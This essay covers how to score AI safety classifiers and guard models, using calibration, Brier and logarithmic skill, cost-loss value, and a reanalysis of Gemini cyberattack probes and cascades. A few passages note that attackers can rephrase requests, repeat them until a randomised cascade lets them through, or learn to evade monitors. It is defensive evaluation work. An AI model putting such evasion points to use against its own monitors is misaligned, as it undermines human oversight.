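Monitor M catches 95% of harm, but its corrected skill is only 0.08 because 91% of its flags are wrong. For a calibrated forecast with two values, the Brier skill equals the squared correlation between flags and outcomes, the measure Doolittle published in 1885. Correcting the probabilities also improves Finley's tornado forecasts. Their Brier skill is −0.90 if they are read as probabilities of 100% and 0%, and 0.14 with the frequencies that Köppen calculated from the same data, 28% and 0.9%.

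### Correcting the odds

The correction in the last column multiplies the odds of harm by a ratio of base rates. If the probabilities are calibrated for a base rate of π₁ and the new base rate is π₂, then:

**new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]**

A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. To adjust from a balanced test set to a base rate of 0.1%, divide the odds by 999. For a flagged session, this gives Monitor M's deployed precision of 8.7%. After a pass, the odds fall from 5:99 to about 1:20,000. A stated probability of 50% would become 0.1%.

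Some guard models have a base rate built into their output. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods. Lek and colleagues convert the score to a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common. An operator who knows the real base rate of unsafe text can add the logarithm of its odds to the score before converting it. At a base rate of 0.1%, this means subtracting 6.9.

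Like the earlier precision figures, the correction assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If real traffic raised Monitor M's false positive rate from 1% to 2%, the skill of the corrected probabilities would fall from 0.08 to less than 0.01.

The operator also needs a reasonable estimate of the base rate, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the operator corrects for a base rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.2%, Monitor M has a skill of 0.12, compared with 0.15 if the operator had corrected for the true rate. If the true rate is 0.05%, its skill is less than 0.01, compared with 0.04.

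### How well calibrated are guard models?

Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Studies of their calibration usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a guard's confidence in its verdicts and the share of those verdicts that are correct, calculated over groups of cases with similar confidence.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several were at least 90% confident in most of their verdicts. On prompts designed as jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which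 language model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala.

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve calibration without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, which moves overconfident probabilities towards 50%. When the constant was fitted on one dataset and applied to the rest, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. Temperature scaling would also be the wrong correction for a change in base rate, because it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's bias from its output on a blank input. It slightly improved the other five prompt guards but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

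Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. The largest Qwen3Guard model had the best average area under the precision-recall curve but an ECE of 13.8%. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models had an ECE of 3% on one set of responses and 65% on a set of entirely harmless prompts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports relatively good initial calibration for Granite Guardian models on the BeaverTails dataset. The proportion of harmful cases differs greatly between these datasets, so a guard's ECE on one is a poor guide to its ECE on another.

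Such changes tend to harm ranking less than calibration. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, their AUROC stayed high, but even the lowest ECE was 20.6%. Monitor M in the table above also has an unchanged AUROC and a large calibration error.

Guards that reason in writing before giving a verdict can have a different problem. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and that it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%. The odds correction cannot help because it leaves probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. When this guard passed the half of cases it was least confident about to another system,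 the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Poor calibration can also make a guard look better than it is when the guard decides only the cases in which it is confident and sends the rest for review. *UniGuard* (2026) tested such a guard. Without the paper's calibration method, the guard had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it would have sent most cases for review.

A low ECE is weak evidence that probabilities are good when harm is rare. Monitor M's balanced probabilities have an ECE of 5.7% in deployment, lower than the average ECE of any guard that Lek and colleagues tested, but their Brier skill is −11. The ECE is low because 99% of sessions are unflagged, and the calibration gap for those is under five percentage points. As *RCProb* points out, uninformative probabilities can also have a small calibration error. The constant forecast, for example, has an ECE of zero.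 Reports should therefore include a proper score alongside ECE.

### When a skill score is improper

A skill score can be improper even if the score inside it is proper. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, in *Verification*, cite Murphy (1973) for this result. A skill score divides by the reference's score, which also depends on the outcome, so the division changes how much each outcome counts.

This matters most when an evaluator averages skill scores from small batches. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 sessions a week on Monitor M's service, calculates each week's Brier skill against a constant forecast of 0.1%, and averages the weekly figures. About 37% of weeks will have no harmful sessions. In those weeks, the constant forecast's squared errors add up to 0.001, while a rule that gives every session a probability of zero makes no error, so its skill is 1. In the other weeks, the rule's skill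 is just below 0. Its long-run average skill is therefore about 0.37, although it uses no information from the sessions.

Monitor M, with its corrected probabilities, raises about ten false alarms in a week without harm. Their squared errors add up to about 0.075, so its skill for that week is about −74. A developer trying to maximise average weekly skill would therefore do better to replace Monitor M with the rule.

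Summing the squared errors over all weeks before dividing avoids this. The rule then has a skill of −0.001, and Monitor M has a skill of 0.08. In a large pool of sessions, no single outcome changes the denominator much, so the incentive to misstate probabilities nearly disappears.

A skill score is proper for any number of cases if its denominator is fixed in advance. This is because a proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast world events, includes a proof that its own Brier skill score is strictly proper for each question. A developer choosing between two versions of a classifier can also avoid the issue by comparing their plain Brier scores on the same sessions.

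### Brier or logarithmic score?

Both scores are strictly proper, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. With its corrected probabilities, Monitor M has a Brier skill of 0.08 and a logarithmic skill of 0.52.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In one of his examples, an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same as Monitor M's base rate. One forecast always gives a probability of 0, and the other always gives 1 in 400. The first gets a better expected Brier score, although it implies that the event is impossible. Jewson considers the second a reasonable attempt at estimating a very small probability. Serafini and colleagues show more generally that when an event's true probability is below 50%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true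 probability. This is because the forecast affects the expected score only through (p − q)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between Jewson's two forecasts, though. Against the constant forecast of 0.1%, the forecast of zero has a skill of −0.001 and the forecast of 1 in 400 has a skill of −0.002. On the logarithmic score, the forecast of 1 in 400 has a skill of −0.07, and the forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs. In the paper on heatwaves, the logarithmic score is preferred for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

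The main objection to the logarithmic score is its infinite penalty, which applies only when a forecast calls something impossible and it then occurs. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four agencies' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean agency's forecast beat one of the others on the Brier score, but its average logarithmic score was infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the infinite penalty as a value judgement that some authors reject.

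Guard models can get extreme logarithmic scores too. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an average Brier score of 0.127, ninth among the 13 guards, and an average logarithmic score of 1.69, by far the worst. Giving every case a probability of 50% would score 0.25 and 0.69 respectively. Llama Guard 4 does clearly better than that on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic score, a pattern that very confident mistakes produce.

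One common remedy is to raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor, which keeps the penalty finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that a floor makes the logarithmic score improper. With that paper's floor of 0.001, reporting zero gets a better expected score than reporting the true probability whenever the true probability is below about 0.27%. Monitor M's base rate is in that range. The Brier score needs no floor because its penalty is always finite.

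A much lower floor makes this problem negligible but leaves the logarithmic score unstable. In a test of 10,000 sessions with ten harmful ones, the constant forecast of 0.1% has a total logarithmic score of 79. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, a single harmful session to which the classifier assigned a probability of zero would add 34.5 to its total, reducing its skill by 0.44. The Brier score is stable because its penalty for a harmful session is almost the same whether the forecast was zero or 0.1% (1 and 0.998, respectively).

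Serafini and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on the task, and suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can put lives at risk. By that reasoning, the logarithmic score is the better choice for a safety classifier if confident misses are the main concern and the test set is large. The Brier score is safer for small test sets and for guards that output probabilities of exactly zero. Publishing both takes little effort, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at individual thresholds.

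### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve shows a forecast's score at every decision threshold. Suppose an operator acts on every case with a stated probability above a threshold θ. The score at θ is the average penalty over all cases, with a penalty of 2θ for each false alarm, 2(1 − θ) for each miss, and zero for each correct decision. A low threshold therefore suits an operator who considers misses much worse than false alarms. At θ = 50%, the score is the ordinary error rate. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score.

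The next table gives Monitor M's skill at five thresholds in deployment, compared with the constant forecast of 0.1%.

| Threshold | Balanced probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1% | −9.1 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10% | −0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | −9.0 | 0 |

With corrected probabilities, Monitor M is very useful at low thresholds. At thresholds above 8.7%, its skill is zero because no session has a high enough probability to justify acting. With balanced probabilities, an operator with a 1% threshold would act on every session, since even unflagged ones have a stated probability of 4.8%. At a 5% threshold, the operator would act on the same sessions with either set of probabilities, so the miscalibration has no effect.

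The curve also shows why Monitor M's two skill figures differ. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so about 83% of the constant forecast's Brier score comes from thresholds above 8.7%, where the corrected monitor makes the same decisions as the constant forecast. The logarithmic score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, weights thresholds in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Only about 31% of the constant forecast's logarithmic score comes from thresholds above 8.7%. For an operator who would act on a 1% chance of harm, the logarithmic skill of 0.52 therefore summarises Monitor M better than the Brier skill of 0.08, although the figure of 0.85 at the 1% threshold is more relevant than either.

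If one forecast's curve is below another's at every threshold, the first forecast is better on every strictly proper score, so choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores does not affect the ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this pattern for solar flare forecasts, with the US agency's curve below the Korean agency's. Curves can also coincide over part of the range. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives a simulated example with two forecasts that never exceed 50%. Any score based only on thresholds above 50% ranks them equally, even though one makes better use of the available information. The curve for Monitor M's corrected probabilities is never above the one for its balanced probabilities, so the corrected probabilities do at least as well on every proper score.

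## Putting unequal costs of error into the comparison

Monitor M's usefulness depends on the operator's threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much acting costs compared with the loss it prevents. Meteorologists have modelled this trade-off since the 1920s, and their model yields a skill score based on expenses instead of errors.

### The cost-loss model

David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms. Without protection, ice causes a loss L. If the probability of ice is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so protection is cheaper whenever q is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio α.

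Suppose that reviewing a session on Monitor M's service costs $5 and prevents a loss of $500 if the session is harmful. The cost-loss ratio is then 1%, and the operator should review any session with more than a 1% chance of harm. A false alarm wastes $5, and a miss costs $495 more than a hit, so one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms.

Without a classifier, the operator can review every session or none. The reference is the cheaper of the two. The table gives the average expense per session as a fraction of L, where π is the base rate, H is recall and F is the false positive rate.

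| Policy | Average expense | Monitor M's service, per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | α | $5,000,000 |
| Never act | π | $500,000 |
| Act on flags | Fα(1 − π) + Hπα + (1 − H)π | $79,700 |
| Act only on harmful sessions | πα | $5,000 |

The $79,700 consists of 10,940 reviews at $5 and 50 misses at $500. Putting these expenses into the general skill formula gives the relative economic value:

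**V = [min(α, π) − Fα(1 − π) + Hπ(1 − α) − π] / [min(α, π) − πα]**

For Monitor M, V is (500,000 − 79,700)/(500,000 − 5,000), or 0.85, so the operator gets 85% of the saving a perfect monitor would bring. If a review cost $50 instead of $5, α would be 10%. Following the flags would then cost $572,000, which is more than the $500,000 lost by never acting, and V would be −0.16.

### How value depends on the cost-loss ratio

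The formula simplifies on each side of the base rate:

**V = H − F × [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − π)/π], if α ≥ π**

**V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × [(1 − α)/α] × [π/(1 − π)], if α ≤ π**

The first expression decreases as α rises, and the second increases. V therefore peaks where they meet, at α = π, where both equal the Peirce score, H − F. Monitor M's Peirce score of 0.94 is therefore its value to the operator who benefits most from it.

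| Cost-loss ratio | False alarms as bad as one miss | Cheaper simple policy | V of Monitor M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99,999 | Always act | −4.0 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | Always act | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 999 | Equal | 0.94 |
| 1% | 99 | Never act | 0.85 |
| 5% | 19 | Never act | 0.42 |
| 10% | 9 | Never act | −0.16 |
| 50% | 1 | Never act | −9.04 |

The −9.04 in the last row equals Monitor M's skill against "never flag" on accuracy, because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That assumption is widespread. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at two of them.

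V is positive only if acting on a flag and letting an unflagged session pass are both worthwhile. The first requires precision to be above α, and the second requires the share of unflagged sessions that are harmful to be below α. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, proves the equivalent conditions for medical predictions. Monitor M meets both conditions for any α between 0.005% and 8.7%. Finley's tornado forecasts met both for any α between 0.9% and 28%, so they were worth following for anyone deciding whether to take shelter whose α was in that range.

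Richardson lists estimates of the cost–loss ratio α from studies of real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Economic considerations suggest that low ratios are more common than high ones. At low ratios, forecasts of rare events can be valuable even if their Brier skill is low. One set of European forecasts of heavy rain, which fell 2% of the time, had a Brier skill of 0.06 but a maximum value of about 0.6.

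An operator with an α of 10% can avoid the value of −0.16 by ignoring Monitor M's flags, which would give a value of 0, and might do better still by raising the monitor's threshold. Richardson found that weather forecasts expressed as probabilities helped a much wider range of users than a single yes/no forecast, because each user could choose a threshold to suit their costs. Vendors can give their customers the same choice by supplying scores as well as flags.

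### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

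With n patients and a threshold t, which plays the same role as α:

**net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)**

The study includes a test with a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03. Using the test is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0 at this threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the test's net benefit is 0.035, compared with 0.053 for biopsying everyone, so a doctor who is more worried about cancer should skip the test and biopsy everyone.

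A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, along with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at a threshold of 20% because they consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

When α is at or above the base rate, V is the net benefit divided by the base rate. At an α of 1%, Monitor M has a net benefit of 0.00085, equivalent to catching about 850 harmful sessions per million with no false alarms. Dividing by the base rate of 0.001 gives a V of 0.85. V is easier to read than net benefit, which looks tiny for any monitor of rare harm. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives formulas for "relative utility" above and below the base rate that are algebraically equivalent to V.

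*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, traces net benefit back to Peirce, the philosopher who criticised Finley's scoring. Peirce's formula adds a profit for each hit and subtracts a loss for each false alarm. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so his forecasts yielded a net profit if the profit from a hit was more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm.

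### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built unequal costs into their tests of cyberattack detectors for Gemini. They compared 13 probes and three prompted Gemini models on nine sets of prompts, which fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary traffic:** one set of short coding prompts and one of very long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens because they include whole code repositories.
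- **Hard benign cases:** legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and longer conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious.
- **Attacks:** short, long and multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories.

Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error that gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard benign cases a weight of 2. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but considered occasional ones on hard benign cases acceptable.

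They do not compare these errors with a rule that never flags anything. The comparison below is a new recalculation from their published error rates, and its skill figures do not appear in their paper. The first step is to establish how the weights apply. Giving each of the nine sets its own weight would produce an error of 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the paper reports 2.04%. Averaging within the three groups first gives the right answer. Flash flagged 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 16.9% of hard benign ones, and missed 11.5% of attacks:

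**(50 × 0.5% + 2 × 16.9% + 5 × 11.5%) / 57 = 2.04%**

The same method reproduces the paper's other results to within rounding. A rule that never flags raises no false alarms and misses every attack, so its weighted error is 5/57, or 8.77%. Flagging everything would give 52/57, or 91%, so "never flag" is the better reference.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard benign prompts flagged | Weighted error | Skill against "never flag" |
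|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 88% | 0.5% | 17% | 2.04% | 0.77 |
| Probe selected for further tests | 83% | 1.0% | 9% | 2.64% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 71% | 0.5% | 20% | 3.71% | 0.58 |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 41% | 0.8% | 10% | 6.18% | 0.30 |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 93% | 7.3% | 46% | 8.63% | 0.02 |
| MultiMax probe, trained as an attention probe | 97% | 23% | 44% | 21.93% | −1.50 |
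| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 85% | 42% | 8% | 38.14% | −3.35 |

The probe with the highest recall (97%) is one of the two that do worse than never flagging. The two MultiMax probes in the table score a prompt by its most suspicious tokens, and a prompt of a million tokens has many chances to contain a suspicious one. Kramár and colleagues had chosen the thresholds on short prompts, and the probes flagged 44% and 82% of the very long ordinary prompts, compared with 1.9% and 1.1% of the short ones. An operator who saw these results could raise the thresholds until the probes at least matched never flagging.

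The negative skills also depend on how much weight the very long prompts get. Averaging within groups gives them half the weight of ordinary traffic. If they were 1% of ordinary prompts and nothing else changed, the skills in the last three rows would be 0.63, 0.56 and 0.62. The table's skills are appropriate for a service where developers routinely submit whole repositories, but are probably far too low for most others.

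Dividing the weighted error by 5/57 shows what the weights imply:

**skill = recall − 10 × (false positive rate on ordinary traffic) − 0.4 × (false positive rate on hard benign cases)**

This has the same form as V. The factor of 10 multiplies rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the factor doesn't mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, a factor of 10 would correspond to an α of about 1%, so one miss would be as bad as about 100 false alarms. If 1% were attacks, one miss would be as bad as about ten. The low weight on hard benign cases may also reflect their rarity. If they were 4% as common as ordinary prompts, weights of 50 and 2 would treat a false alarm on either kind as equally bad.

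An appendix to the paper gives results for the team's earlier weighting, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. "Never flag" would score 1/53, or 1.89%, under this weighting. Flash's skill falls to 0.30, while the selected probe's falls only to 0.53. Flash drops from first place to eighth, largely because the team could adjust the probes' thresholds to this weighting, but Flash has no threshold. Five of the 15 classifiers in the appendix have negative skill, including the moving-average linear probe at −1.07.

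Kramár and colleagues say they changed the weight because the earlier one led to extremely high miss rates. They used another weighting when searching for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. The best probes clearly beat "never flag" under both published weightings, but Flash beats the probes under only one of them. Wide error bars also make the order of the leading methods uncertain.

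### Who sets the weights?

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the threshold in medicine as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. A patient with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold is unrelated to the real harms and benefits of the action.

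The losses from a safety classifier's false alarms and misses often fall on different people. Suppose that a harmful session on Monitor M's service causes a $500 loss, of which the company bears only $50 and outsiders bear the rest. With a review cost of $5, the company's own α is 10%, and the monitor's value to it is −0.16. Counting everyone's losses, α is 1% and the value is 0.85. A company that considered only its own expenses would switch off a monitor that is well worth its cost to society. A company can also keep a monitor that isn't worth its cost to society, since it may ignore some of the harm to a researcher whose legitimate request is refused.

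Accuracy and AUROC weight the two kinds of error even when the evaluator hasn't chosen weights. Reporting accuracy sets α at 50%. Flores and colleagues cite a result by the statistician David Hand showing that AUROC averages over costs, with the distribution of the model's own scores determining which costs count most. Two classifiers compared on AUROC may therefore be judged with different weightings of those costs.

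A developer could make manipulation harder by fixing the weights before the test, with input from people outside the company. It could also publish the error rates for each group of cases so that readers can apply their own weights. The recalculation of the Gemini results was possible only because Kramár and colleagues had published these rates.

### Catastrophic losses of unknown size

For the most serious misuse, nobody knows L even approximately. L is an average over harmful sessions, most of which would probably lead to nothing. Suppose a monitor with Monitor M's error rates checks sessions for help with biological weapons, a disaster would cost $10 billion, and a review costs $5.

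| Chance that a harmful session leads to disaster | Average loss | α | V | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $10 | 50% | −9.0 | Never act |
| 1 in a million | $10,000 | 0.05% | 0.89 | Act on flags |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.0005% | −9.0 | Always act |

All three estimates might be defensible, so a single value of V would be misleading. It is better to report V over a range of cost-loss ratios, as Google DeepMind did for its weather model in *GenCast* (2023) because ratios vary so much between users. The break-even points are also useful because a reader can judge whether the average loss is likely to fall between them without settling on one figure. With a $5 review, acting on Monitor M's flags is the best of the three policies if the average loss is between about $58 and $99,000.

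The value in the table's first row is negative because false alarms do too much harm, so the operator should ignore the flags, while the value in the last row is negative because misses do too much harm, so the operator should review everything. If acting means refusing the request, "always act" amounts to closing the service, and the practical choices would be to lower the monitor's threshold, restrict access to trusted users or remove the dangerous capability from the model.

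Averaging V over the range can be misleading. Suppose the loss on Monitor M's service is equally likely to be $100 or $5,000. V is 0.42 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, for an average of 0.68. But the potential savings are about 50 times larger in the second case. Dividing the total savings across both cases by the total potential savings gives 0.93, which is the right figure for an operator who wants to minimise the average expense.

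Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about net benefit in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. They show that net benefit and the loss plotted on a Murphy curve always favour the same model at any one threshold, but that neither can be averaged across thresholds without further assumptions about costs. For an operator who can rule out some cost ratios, Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that averages the loss only over a plausible range of thresholds. This answers a common objection from medical researchers that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use.

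Minimising average expense may be the wrong aim when one loss could be ruinous. Richardson extends the model by replacing money with utility, a measure of how strongly someone prefers each outcome. A risk-averse person will start paying for protection at a probability below C/L. The formula for V stays the same, but a lower ratio replaces α.

### Limited reviewers and two-stage monitors

The cost-loss model assumes that the operator can act on every flag. If reviewers can handle only 2,000 of Monitor M's 10,940 flags per million sessions and choose them at random, they will find about 174 harmful sessions instead of 950. At an α of 1%, V falls from 0.85 to 0.16. Reviewing the highest-scoring sessions first would probably find more, but the monitor's recall and false positive rate at its usual threshold are not enough to calculate how many more.

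Flores and colleagues distinguish such fixed quotas from decisions that an operator can make independently. They show that with a quota of K reviews, precision among the top K cases, recall among the top K and net benefit all rank classifiers in the same order. The quota rules out "always act", so a suitable reference is to review K sessions at random. On Monitor M's service, 2,000 random reviews would find about two harmful sessions.

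V also leaves out what the operator pays to run the monitor on each session. Vickers and colleagues subtract a similar cost, called "test harm", from net benefit. If Monitor M cost 2.5 cents a session, its value at an α of 1% would fall from 0.85 to 0.80. At 42 cents a session, the running cost would cancel the saving.

A cascade can reduce both the review cost and the running cost. Suppose a language model checks the sessions Monitor M flags, at 5 cents each, and passes 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones to human reviewers. The reviewers then see about 1,350 sessions per million, 63% of them harmful. The effect on value depends on the price of a review.

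| Cost of a human review | α | V of Monitor M alone | V of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| $50 | 10% | −0.16 | 0.80 |

When reviews cost $50 each, the monitor is worse than having no monitor, but adding the second stage makes it very useful. At $5 per review, the savings from fewer reviews don't exceed the losses from the 95 harmful sessions that the second stage wrongly discards.

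The second stage also changes the best threshold for the first. With $50 reviews, sending a session straight to a human is worthwhile only if its chance of harm is above 10%. Sending it to the language model is worthwhile above about 0.6%, because a false alarm then usually costs only 5 cents. This assumes the model's error rates stay the same for these sessions. A first-stage classifier can therefore reasonably flag 10% of all traffic, as one did in Anthropic's cascade. It would be a mistake to judge that classifier by its precision, or by V calculated with the cost of a refusal.

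Kramár and colleagues paired their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies prompts it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. To set the two cut-offs, the method starts with every prompt assigned to Flash, then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that add the least weighted error per Flash call avoided. The error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of prompts. One probe and Flash combination had a lower error than Flash alone with roughly a fiftieth of the computation, although the confidence intervals for most combinations overlapped.

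An operator with a fixed budget might get slightly better performance from such a cascade by choosing at random between two pairs of cut-offs. Kramár and colleagues caution against this when screening for misuse, because an attacker could repeat a request until the random choice let it through.

### Deterrence and displacement

Richardson's formula is valid only if the consequences of each action stay the same over time, and Flores and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed base rate. Both assumptions suit weather forecasting, since gritting a road doesn't change the weather. They suit misuse detection less well, because attackers respond to being caught.

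Suppose Monitor M deters half of the attackers, so that harmful sessions fall from 1,000 to 500 per million. With a $5 review and a $500 loss, V falls from 0.85 to 0.75, because there is less harm left to catch but the number of false alarms barely changes. The monitor looks worse even though it is doing more good. The operator's total expense is $64,850, compared with $500,000 without a monitor. Monitor M therefore saves about $435,000, but a calculation based on current traffic would give only about $185,000.

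Attackers who persist have the opposite effect. If 60% of the people Monitor M catches succeed later by rephrasing their request or using another service, catching a session prevents only $200 of loss on average. Richardson's general version of the model covers this case by dividing the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting can prevent, so the cost-loss ratio rises from 1% to 2.5% and V falls to 0.69. Acting on the flags would no longer be worthwhile if it prevented less than about 12% of the loss.

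These effects could be larger than the differences between competing classifiers, and a fixed test set cannot measure either. An operator could introduce a monitor in some regions before others and compare the rates of harm, but would need a way to find harm without relying on the monitor's flags. Otherwise, the operator could not distinguish attackers who had learned to evade the monitor from those who had given up.

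## How pooled test sets create skill that is not there

Most test sets for safety classifiers combine several sources, and the share of harmful cases can differ greatly from one source to another. For example, a test set may combine jailbreaks that are all harmful with office emails that are all harmless. A classifier can do well on the combined set by recognising where each prompt came from, even if it cannot tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one of the same kind. Meteorologists have the same problem when they combine forecasts for places with different climates into a single score.

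### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where forecasters can learn each island's climate but cannot predict its weather. Daily maximum temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +d on one island and −d on the other. To forecast whether the temperature will exceed zero, forecasters draw 100 random temperatures from the island's own climate and count how many are above zero. The draws are unrelated to that day's weather, so the forecasts should have no skill.

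Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored both islands together with the usual formulas. The Brier skill, the AUROC and the Gilbert skill score all rose as d increased. When the climates were very different, the random forecasts got nearly perfect scores. The usual formulas take climatology from the pooled data, which gives a 50% chance on both islands, so a forecaster can beat it just by knowing which island the forecast is for.

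The effect also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day across the contiguous United States. Pooling all the locations in one table gave a Gilbert skill score of about 0.415. Sorting the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell, then averaging the groups' scores, gave about 0.28. The forecasts had real skill, but pooling raised the score by nearly half.

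### Two sources of prompts

Suppose a test set takes equal numbers of prompts from two sources. In source A, 90% of prompts are harmful, and in source B, 10% are. A classifier recognises only which source a prompt came from, and predicts that the prompt's probability of being harmful is the share of harmful prompts in that source.

Of the harmful prompts, 90% come from A, and 90% of the harmless ones come from B. If we pair a random harmful prompt with a random harmless one, the harmful prompt therefore scores higher 81% of the time and ties 18% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

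| | Both sources pooled | Within A | Within B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score of the classifier | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier skill | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison in a pooled AUROC:

**pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within sources) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between sources)**

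Here λ is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which both cases come from the same source. It is 0.18 in the example, so the pooled figure mostly measures how well the classifier ranks cases from A above cases from B. In HalluScan, the hallucination benchmark described earlier, λ is 0.13, which explains why scoring each response by its dataset's hallucination rate gives an AUROC of 0.91.

Bulut applied the formula to probes that use the first few tokens of an attempt to predict whether a language model will solve a maths problem. A reconstruction of one published probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across attempts at many problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. The probe was probably detecting how hard each problem was.

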